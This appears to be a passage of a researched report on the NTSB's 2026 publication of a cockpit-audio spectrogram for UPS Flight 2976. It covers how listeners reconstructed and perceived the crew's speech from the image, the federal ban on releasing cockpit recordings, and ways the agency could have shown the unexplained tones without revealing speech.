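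Reading a transcript also changes what a person hears. The classic demonstration uses sine-wave speech, made of pure tones that follow the formants of a spoken sentence. Davis writes in *An Introduction to Sine-Wave Speech* that most people at first hear simultaneous whistles or science fiction sounds, but hear the same sounds as fully intelligible speech once they have heard the original sentence.

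Sometimes listeners only need to know that a sound is speech to understand it. Haskins Laboratories' *Demos* describe listeners who thought they were hearing "bad electronic music" or "radio interference", while others, who had been asked to transcribe a strangely synthesised sentence, readily reported its words. *On the Bistability of Sine Wave Analogues of Speech*, by Remez, Pardo and colleagues, adds that the voice still sounds highly unnatural to people who understand it. In a study cited in *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception*, 16 young adults got about 87 percent of the key words right after very little training, so the words are in the signal and people mostly need to learn how to listen for them.

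In *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (2013), Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues measured the effect of text more precisely with noise-vocoded words. Noise vocoding divides speech into frequency channels and replaces the sound in each with noise that follows its changes in loudness. In a pilot test without text, people identified about 3 percent of words with two channels, 17 percent with four and 68 percent with eight.

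In the main experiment, 19 listeners rated the clarity of single spoken words from 1 to 8. Each word came with matching text, a different written word, or meaningless characters. Matching text made the speech seem clearer, and mismatching text made it seem less clear. Matching text helped most when the speech had a moderate amount of detail, but even one-channel speech, which nobody can understand unaided, seemed clearer with matching text than with the wrong word. Text shown 800 milliseconds before the word had more effect than text shown 800 milliseconds after it started. Sohoglu and colleagues concluded that text changes how the brain processes the sound, not only how people judge it afterwards.

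The same effect can make people hear words that nobody said. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played 50 students an emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. A police officer had heard a confession in four seconds of heavy breathing and perhaps some words, but phonetics experts for both the prosecution and the defence agreed that he was wrong. None of the students heard the confession unprompted. When the researchers told them that some people heard it, about half agreed, and nearly all of those who received this suggestion first were confident. The share who heard no words fell from 38 percent to 14 percent after one suggested phrase and 12 percent after a second.

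Listeners can accept an invented phrase more readily than the one police proposed. The Research Hub for Language in Forensic Evidence's *Research report* describes a 2018 experiment in which Helen Fraser played 76 people an indistinct covert recording and then asked one group to find "Adelaide bank account", a phrase she had made up. In that group, 68 percent said they definitely heard it and the other 32 percent thought they did. In the other group, only 28 percent heard, or thought they heard, the phrase that police had put forward in the real trial. Fraser's phrase partly matched what some people heard unprompted, since a quarter of the listeners had written "bank account" before anyone suggested it.

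Audio enhancement can combine with this effect. The University of Melbourne's *Research Report* describes a documentary whose makers said enhancement had revealed four incriminating phrases in an unintelligible recording. Fraser played both versions to people who knew nothing about the recording. The enhanced version was less harsh but no more intelligible, and nobody heard anything like the four phrases until she suggested them.

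The NTSB's transcript is much more reliable than these examples, because a group of specialists made it from the original recording. A listener who hears its words in a clip is therefore probably hearing what the crew said. But a listener who has read the transcript can't tell how much of the speech survived in the clip, and may hear whole sentences where someone who hasn't read it would catch two or three words.

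### Which labels fit

The NTSB called the clips "approximations". The word fits recovered speech and most repaired speech, but not a cloned reading of the transcript, which may share only its words with the recording. The NTSB statement doesn't mention comparing any clip with the recording, so the word doesn't establish how close the clips were to it.

Homendy called the posts "manipulated". All reconstructed audio is manipulated in a weak sense, because someone processed data to make it. Most people would take the word to mean that someone had changed what the crew said or how they sounded, and that claim would need evidence of repair, cloning or editing. The clip that Skores describes included the NTSB's tests on another aircraft, so it could mislead listeners who thought all of it came from Flight 2976, even if nobody had altered the crew's speech.

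The headline of Godlewski's article uses a much stronger word, "fabricated". That would be accurate if the voices were cloned or if a repair model had invented the words. The photo caption about people using AI to "animate" the transcripts describes cloning, so it would also need evidence that the voices were cloned.

The simplest explanation for the clip Skores describes is recovered speech, possibly with some repair. The clip includes cockpit tests from a different airplane, which someone converting the PDF's spectrograms would have come across but someone cloning the voices from the transcript would have had no reason to add. The background noise is weaker evidence for recovered speech, because anyone can add noise to a fake afterwards. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in different accents, found that some cloning models copy the speaker and accent from a voice sample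 but leave out its background noise. Enhancement models remove noise on purpose.

TechCrunch's word "resurrect" fits recovered speech in the sense of making old sounds audible again, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the software could make the pilots say new sentences, which requires voice cloning.

### Did the pilots sound calm?

After hearing reconstructed audio, Manley told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public that the pilots "sounded a lot calmer" than they did in the transcript, and that this made them seem more professional. His inference that they kept their composure depends on whether the clip preserved the features that make a voice sound calm.

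The main vocal cues to emotion are pitch, pace and loudness. In an example from *Enhancing In-the-Wild Speech Emotion Conversion with Resynthesis-based Duration Modeling* (2025), software rendered the same speech in a very calm and a very agitated style. The agitated version had a higher and more variable pitch, and one voiced segment was noticeably shorter.

The reconstruction preserves a speaker's pace best, because the spectrogram shows when each syllable starts and stops, and phase retrieval hardly shifts those times. The pace is therefore right if the time axis is right. The reconstruction can also preserve the pattern of pitch if the frames are long enough to show separate harmonics. For example, if a speaker's pitch rises from 120 to 140 Hz and the frequency bins are 31.25 Hz apart, the fundamental moves by less than one bin, but the tenth harmonic moves from 1,200 to 1,400 Hz, which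 is more than six bins. If the frames are too short, the rise disappears, and a method that sets every phase to zero may replace it with a monotone.

Loudness is recovered less reliably because it depends on the colour scale. A wrong guess about the scale's range can shrink the difference between a shout and normal speech, and a shout louder than the scale's maximum also loses its peaks.

Misread axes can make speech sound calmer or more agitated, but the losses mostly make it sound calmer, because they flatten pitch and weaken shouts. A poor reconstruction of frightened pilots might therefore give the same impression as a good reconstruction of calm ones.

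Repair could add to this, because PASE and the URGENT systems learned largely from recordings of people reading aloud. A model that fills gaps with typical speech may well fill them with a reader's even tone. Rong and colleagues found that their vocoder needed separate acoustic information to preserve the speaker's voice. They use the same information to preserve pitch and rhythm, but they did not test whether a frightened speaker still sounds frightened after repair.

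In imitated speech, calmness can be a setting. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026), a study of emotion in cloned Mandarin speech, describes a system that transfers a recorded performance into another person's voice and calculates the new pitch as

$$F_t=c\,(F_s-\bar F_s)+\bar F_t$$

F_s is the performer's pitch at a given moment. The barred terms are the average pitches of the performer and the target voice in neutral speech, and c is an "effort factor" that the operator chooses. Suppose the performer averages 110 Hz and rises to 170 Hz in alarm, while the target voice averages 120 Hz. With c = 1, the clone rises to 180 Hz. With c = 0.5, it rises to 150 Hz, and with c = 0, it stays at its 120 Hz average.

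The transcript side of Manley's comparison is also uncertain, because a transcript has no tone of voice. A reader who knows that the airplane is about to crash has to imagine one, and may well imagine panic. Manley's impression could be right simply because the crew sounded calmer than he had imagined. His inference is reasonable if he heard recovered speech with its pitch intact, made by someone who read the spectrogram's axes correctly, but it is unclear which clip he heard or how its maker processed the picture. The crew's professionalism is better judged from their actions and words, which the flight data and the transcript preserve more reliably than any clip.

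### How to test a clip

Anyone with the clip could compute its spectrogram and compare it with the published one, matching the original's frame length, axes and colour scale as closely as possible. Recovered speech should reproduce the published spectrogram well, because phase retrieval works by reducing the difference between the two. They should differ mainly where a label covered the original or where low overlap kept the frames from fitting together.

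Repaired speech should match the spectrogram in most places but contain extra energy where the model filled a gap. If the spectrogram stopped at 4,000 Hz and the clip had a crisp "s" at 6,000 Hz, that sound could not have come from the spectrogram. Within the spectrogram's range, a consonant at −30 decibels where it shows −70 would have 100 times the amplitude it should. Cloned speech should fit worst, since its syllables would rarely start at the right moments or have the same formants. It would also lack the unexplained ringing unless someone had mixed it in.

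A good match does not prove that the clip has the right words. Different sounds can produce the same coarse spectrogram, and where noise covers the speech, a small difference in the image could correspond to a different consonant. Compression by a social media site would also cause slight differences unrelated to how the clip was made.

Listening tests separately measure how much a person can understand without help. The listeners must not have read the transcript and ideally would not know that the sound comes from a crash. As in Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, they would first write down what they heard without any suggestion, or report that they heard no words. A second group could receive a false transcript, to show how easily people hear suggested words that aren't in the clip.

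Listeners can mislead themselves even without a transcript. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) played noise-vocoded speech to 100 listeners and compared the influence of the listeners' own guesses with that of words supplied by the experimenters. The guesses and the supplied words were each correct half the time. People more prone to hallucination were more influenced by their own wrong guesses and relied less on correct words from the experimenters. It would therefore be best to count only each listener's first answer, before replaying the audio makes them more certain of a guess.

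A clip of cloned speech could pass this test, because it would be the easiest kind to understand. The test also requires playing the crew's last words to strangers. Researchers could avoid that by recording invented sentences in simulated cockpit noise, publishing the spectrogram at the same size and measuring how many words people understand after reconstruction. This would measure how well the method works but wouldn't verify any particular clip.

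The most decisive check would be to compare the reconstruction with the sealed recording, which the NTSB could do without releasing any audio. Its staff could count wrong, missing and added words and measure how well the voices match. *TASLA* (2025), a paper on compact representations of speech, lists measurements suited to the question of calmness: how closely the pitch of two recordings rises and falls together, how often the pitch is badly wrong, and how far the loudness differs over time.

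The pitch measurements could still miss the difference that matters here, which is how much the pitch rises. If a crew member's pitch went from 100 to 120 to 140 Hz and the clip's went from 110 to 120 to 130 Hz, the two would be perfectly correlated and never more than 10 percent apart. But the clip's pitch would rise only half as much, so the speaker would sound calmer than he had been. The NTSB would also have to compare the pitch ranges directly.

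## Whether a published spectrogram counts as a published recording

Federal law prohibits the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings but requires it to publish the relevant parts of their transcripts. The law does not mention spectrograms, and no court appears to have ruled on whether publishing one counts as publishing part of a recording. The answer mostly affects what the agency can put in future dockets, because the ban does not apply to the people who made the clips.

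### The ban and its exceptions

Section 1114(c) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, bars the Board from publicly disclosing "any part of a cockpit voice or video recorder recording" related to an accident it investigates. The same sentence bars disclosure of any part of a transcript of what crew members and ground stations said.

There are exceptions. The Board "shall make public any part of a transcript" that it decides is relevant, and if it holds a public hearing, it must release that part at the time of the hearing. It must also release relevant still images from a cockpit video and relevant written descriptions of what the video shows. It can refer to any recording in its safety recommendations.

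The exception for still images covers only those "obtained from a video recorder". The Flight 2976 spectrogram came from a voice recorder, so the NTSB can't rely on this exception, even though a spectrogram is a still image in the everyday sense.

### What Flight 1141 changed

Michigan Public traces the law to Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which crashed on takeoff in Dallas in August 1988, killing 14 people. The pilots had failed to set the wing flaps and slats correctly. Shortly before the crash, they had been joking about the dating habits of flight attendants and about leaving something on the recorder in case they crashed. Deseret News' *Flight 1141 crew joked about dating habits* reports that the NTSB left 10 of the recording's 30 minutes out of its transcript because it considered them irrelevant to the investigation.

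The public heard the tape anyway. A Texas state court had ordered Delta to give its copy to a local television station, agency lawyer Christopher Julius explained at the NTSB's *Public Hearing Concerning Aviation Image Recording* (2004). The Board voted 5 to 0 in August 1989 to express regret at the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). One member called such broadcasts "the lurid entertainment of the public", according to the same paper's *Release of Air Crash Tapes Opposed*.

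However, Congress had enacted the ban on the Board in *Public Law 97-309* (1982) in October 1982, almost six years before Flight 1141 crashed. Julius said that this put the Board's existing policy into law, so that the Freedom of Information Act could not force it to release recordings. The ban did not stop the Flight 1141 broadcast, because the tape came from Delta, not the Board.

Congress addressed that gap in the *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990* (1990), which restated the ban and limited how courts and litigants may use recordings. In *Statement signing Independent Safety Board Act*, Bush (1990) wanted to protect recordings from "sensationalism" but still have courts give litigants "prompt and complete disclosure". Flight 1141 therefore led to the rules for courts, but the ban that the NTSB cited in May 2026 already existed.

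### Whom the law binds

Section 1114(c) restricts only the Board. The court rules, now in section 1154, stop parties to a lawsuit from obtaining a recording unless a judge has listened to it privately and decided that they need it for a fair trial. The judge must then issue an order limiting its use to the case. Someone who downloaded a PDF from a public website is neither the Board nor a party to a lawsuit. Section 1155 sets civil penalties for violating certain provisions, but section 1114 isn't one of them.

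The same issue came up in January 2000, when *Dateline NBC* played the final words of the pilots in the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. Aviation Week's *Pilots Angered Over CVR Tape Use* reports that the largest pilots' union objected. According to a pilots' representative at the 2004 hearing, the NTSB had supplied the tape to the Colombian authorities. Another representative asked Julius whether playing it in the US media had broken any US law. He answered, "Not that I'm aware of," and added that it fell outside the NTSB's statutes. Julius worked for the agency that most wanted the tape kept private, though his answer isn't a court ruling.

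Two accounts of Flight 2976 describe the reconstructions themselves as illegal. A summary box above Godlewski's article calls the practice a violation of federal law, and an entry in the OECD database calls it a violation of "federal privacy laws". The OECD labels its text as AI-generated, and the summary box carries an icon for Gemini, Google's AI model. Another version of the box, in FLYING's *NTSB UPS Cockpit Voice Recordings Fabricated With AI*, is closer to the statute because it mentions only that the law prohibits the release of "actual recordings".

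The NTSB did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the agency's full statement, which refers only to a prohibition on public release. Homendy urged the platforms to remove the posts but cited no law that required them to.

Other laws might still apply to particular clips. A family could try suing for emotional distress under state law, but claims for invasion of a person's own privacy usually end when that person dies. Some states protect a dead person's voice from commercial use, which might matter if someone sold a cloned version.

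The First Amendment would make many such claims difficult. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper did not have to pay damages for printing a rape victim's name, which a sheriff's department had mistakenly included in a report it made available to the press. The people who posted clips also started from something the government had published by mistake. Because the ruling protects truthful information, it fits recovered speech best and would not help someone who passed off invented words as the crew's.

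### Was the picture part of the recording?

The argument that the NTSB broke its own ban has three premises:

- The Board may not disclose any part of a cockpit recording.
- Publishing something from which people can recover the speech discloses part of the recording.
- People could recover the crew's speech from this picture.

Despite the words "any part", the ban may cover only recorded speech, because the 1982 Act protected "recordings and transcriptions, in whole or in part, of oral communications". On that reading, the Board could publish a warning tone or an engine noise. Julius read the ban more broadly in 2004, quoting it without the words about oral communications. The narrow reading fits the Board's practice better, since the Board had published spectrograms of cockpit sounds for years, but it still wouldn't allow a spectrogram that includes speech.

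The premise about recoverable speech is the most disputable. A transcript also conveys the words, and the Board must publish the relevant parts. If conveying the words counted as disclosing the recording, the law would both forbid and require publishing those parts. Congress also listed transcripts separately from recordings, which suggests that "part of a recording" doesn't automatically include everything derived from one.

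But the transcript is a weak precedent for the spectrogram. The law bans transcripts too, apart from the parts covered by the exception, and it has no exception for pictures of sound. A transcript also leaves out the sound of the speakers' voices. In a 1990 dispute over the cockpit tape from the space shuttle *Challenger*, a US appeals court held that the sound of the astronauts' voices contained personal information that was not in the transcript NASA had released.

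Any digital recording needs software to turn it into sound, so needing software doesn't rule out a spectrogram as a recording. An MP3 file, for example, stores a compressed description of frequencies and discards some of the original. A reply to the NTSB's statement on X compared the spectrogram to a recording in "a weird file format". The comparison isn't exact, because an MP3 decoder has the information it needs to rebuild the waveform, while someone with a spectrogram has to estimate the phases. But the ban covers any part of a recording.

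A better objection is that recoverability comes in degrees. A loudness chart and a timestamped transcript both show when people spoke, but few people would call either one a disclosure of the sound. The premise needs a threshold, such as intelligible words or a recognisable voice. The Flight 587 spectrograms, which stopped at 100 Hz, would fall below it.

Whether people could recover speech from the Flight 2976 spectrogram is a question of fact. The NTSB acknowledged that people had made "approximations" of the audio, and Manley heard enough in one clip to comment on the pilots' tone, though neither is a controlled test.

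If the speech in the clips did come from the published spectrogram, the NTSB probably disclosed part of the recording. Congress allowed the release of the relevant words but not the sound, and publishing a spectrogram detailed enough to recover a speaker's words, pace and pitch releases some of that sound. The ban makes no exception for accidental disclosure, although section 1114 doesn't set a penalty for the Board.

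### What the NTSB knew

Claburn pointed out that the technique for turning a picture back into audio dates from at least 1984, although the agency's spokesperson said nobody knew it could be done. Jalopnik argues that the real problem was the agency's failure to consider the possibility before publishing the spectrogram.

The agency's safeguards may help explain the failure. As Julius described them in 2004, only four people at the NTSB had automatic permission to hear a recording, and everyone who listened had to sign a log each time. Members of a CVR group could not bring electronic devices into the laboratory, and staff destroyed their notes before the group left. These rules limit who can hear the audio and keep people from carrying it out of the room, but they would not stop an engineer from putting a plot of the same audio in a report unless someone also checked the plot for speech.

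Even an engineer who knew about phase retrieval might have assumed that a small colour figure in a PDF was too crude for it. Running the figure through an existing program would have tested that assumption.

### The case for secrecy and the case for open evidence

Homendy gave three reasons for keeping cockpit audio secret: privacy, the integrity of investigations, and respect for victims and their families. The families' interest is the easiest to understand, because audio, unlike a transcript, can make them hear a relative's voice in the last seconds before a crash. One person who replied to the NTSB supported transparency but doubted that hearing someone's final moments would help the public understand the accident.

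James Johnson, a lawyer for the Air Line Pilots Association, told the 2004 hearing that when cockpit voice recorders became mandatory in 1964, pilots believed investigators would use them only for safety. He said pilots felt "betrayed" when the recordings appeared in lawsuits, and that this was why they so firmly opposed cameras in the cockpit. The NTSB had also argued, when it asked Congress to protect cockpit video, that pilots and airlines would be slower to accept it without protection.

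This is better evidence that leaks make pilots resist new recorders than that leaks make them speak less freely. Crews can't switch off the existing recorder just because they dislike the rules, and Johnson gave no measurements of what they say in front of it. But losing a chance to install better equipment would still harm safety.

*NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder* (2000), an article on an aviation-law website, takes the opposite view, arguing that keeping the tapes private protects poor performance and works against safety. It cites the Cali recording as clear evidence that the crew had ignored sensible procedures and lost track of their surroundings. Lawyers who handle crash cases have an interest in access to such tapes, though, and a transcript can reveal most of the same mistakes. Secrecy can also hide evidence in a crew's favour, as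 Manley suggested when he said that the Flight 2976 pilots sounded calm.

Critics of the NTSB's response were concerned instead about public access to records. The journalist Matthew Keys called it inappropriate for a government agency to pull a repository of public records, "regardless of the reason". Another person expected complaints about the audio to lead the agency to keep whole investigations secret. The law supports that access. The U.S. Code requires the Board to make its records available on request, with listed exceptions, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public docket* (2015) requires it to keep the public docket.

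Later documents from the same investigation show how the public benefits from open dockets. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) used newly posted files to report that UPS had not required the detailed inspections Boeing had recommended years before the crash. UPS replied that Boeing had wrongly told operators that a failure of the part would not endanger a flight. Readers can weigh those claims without hearing the crew. The reasons for secrecy justify withholding a revealing spectrogram, and perhaps closing the dockets briefly while staff look for others, but they don't justify withholding maintenance records for long.

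### Showing the ringing without the speech

The NTSB had a legitimate reason to publish the spectrogram, since someone outside the agency might recognise the unexplained sound. But the agency could have shown the sound in ways that revealed much less speech.

The agency could plot only a narrow band around the ringing, which reportedly lay at about 6.35 kHz. A figure from 6,100 to 6,600 Hz would leave out the formants that distinguish vowels and show little of the speech except some hiss from sounds such as "s". The agency would have to remove the other frequencies before drawing the figure, because cropping a finished picture in a document can leave the hidden pixels in the file, where someone could recover them.

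The band would also leave out the other reported tone, at about 2.1 kHz. Cropping alone can't show that tone without speech, because 2.1 kHz is in the middle of the speech range and even a narrow band there would include part of the formants. A third of 6.35 kHz is about 2.12 kHz, so one source might have produced both tones, as a fundamental and its third harmonic. The ratio could be a coincidence, especially as both figures are second-hand, but a reader who saw only the upper tone could not consider a shared source.

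Averaging over time keeps both tones. The program computes an ordinary spectrogram and replaces each block of N frames with its average power:

$$A(j,k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=jN}^{(j+1)N-1}|X(r,k)|^2$$

Here j is the block number, and X(r,k) is the STFT entry for frame r and frequency bin k. At 125 frames a second, N = 125 gives one column per second. Such columns can show at most one change every two seconds, while the changes most important for understanding speech occur between one and seven times a second. A steady tone stays visible, and may even be easier to see because averaging smooths out random variation in the noise around it. However, nobody could time the start of the ringing to better than about a second, or see it flutter quickly.

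The blocks must not overlap, because if they did, someone who knew the first few values could undo the averaging. Suppose a frequency has power 2, 2, 2, 8 and 5 in five successive frames, and the agency publishes a running average of three frames, which gives 2, 4 and 5. The average rises by 2 when the fourth frame replaces the first, so someone who knows that the first three values were all 2 can work out that the fourth is 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The average then rises by 1, so the fifth is 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. With 125 frames, rounding to the nearest colour would make this harder, but separate blocks avoid the problem.

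Using longer frames is also less safe than averaging. A one-second frame at 16,000 samples a second has 8,001 frequency bins, and fine ripples across those bins preserve the timing of sounds within that second. A small image would lose most of the ripples, but a large one might keep them.

The agency could also blank out every moment when someone is speaking. This works badly in an emergency, when people talk often, and long frames make it worse. Suppose 25 seconds of sound contain 12 separate one-second phrases. If each frame covers 8,192 samples, or 0.512 seconds, a frame that starts up to 0.512 seconds before a phrase can include part of it. The agency would have to blank about 1.5 seconds for each phrase, or 18 of the 25 seconds if the blanks don't overlap. Staff would also have to find every word on the recording, including any they had left out of the transcript as irrelevant.

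Publishing only measurements reveals the least. A table giving the frequency and strength of both tones every second would need 100 numbers for 25 seconds, compared with about 321,000 magnitudes in the invented figure used earlier. This approach has some legal support from the 2004 hearing, where Julius agreed that the NTSB could release a table of instrument readings taken from a cockpit video. However, the exception he relied on covers written descriptions of video, not of sound. The agency had also published its Flight 587 vibration measurements as points on a graph.

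A table can still reveal speech if it lists measurements of the wrong sounds. Sine-wave speech needs only a few tones, so a table listing the strongest frequencies a hundred times a second could preserve words, while one listing measurements of a steady tone once a second could not. The main drawback of a table is that readers have to trust the investigators' choice of what to measure and can't look for a sound the investigators missed.

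For Flight 2976, the best compromise would probably have been to publish one-second averages across the whole frequency range, with a table of the exact frequencies of the two tones. The averages would show roughly how loud the cockpit was in each second without revealing the words. Before publishing any such figure, the NTSB could try to reconstruct the audio itself and play the result to an authorised employee who had not read the transcript.

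The NTSB has not publicly described a rule of this kind. In the May 2026 statement to NPR carried by Michigan Public, its spokesman mentioned additional safeguards but did not say whether the agency had adopted any. By July, the agency was again posting new documents about Flight 2976, as Funk reported, but it had not announced what it would do with spectrograms.
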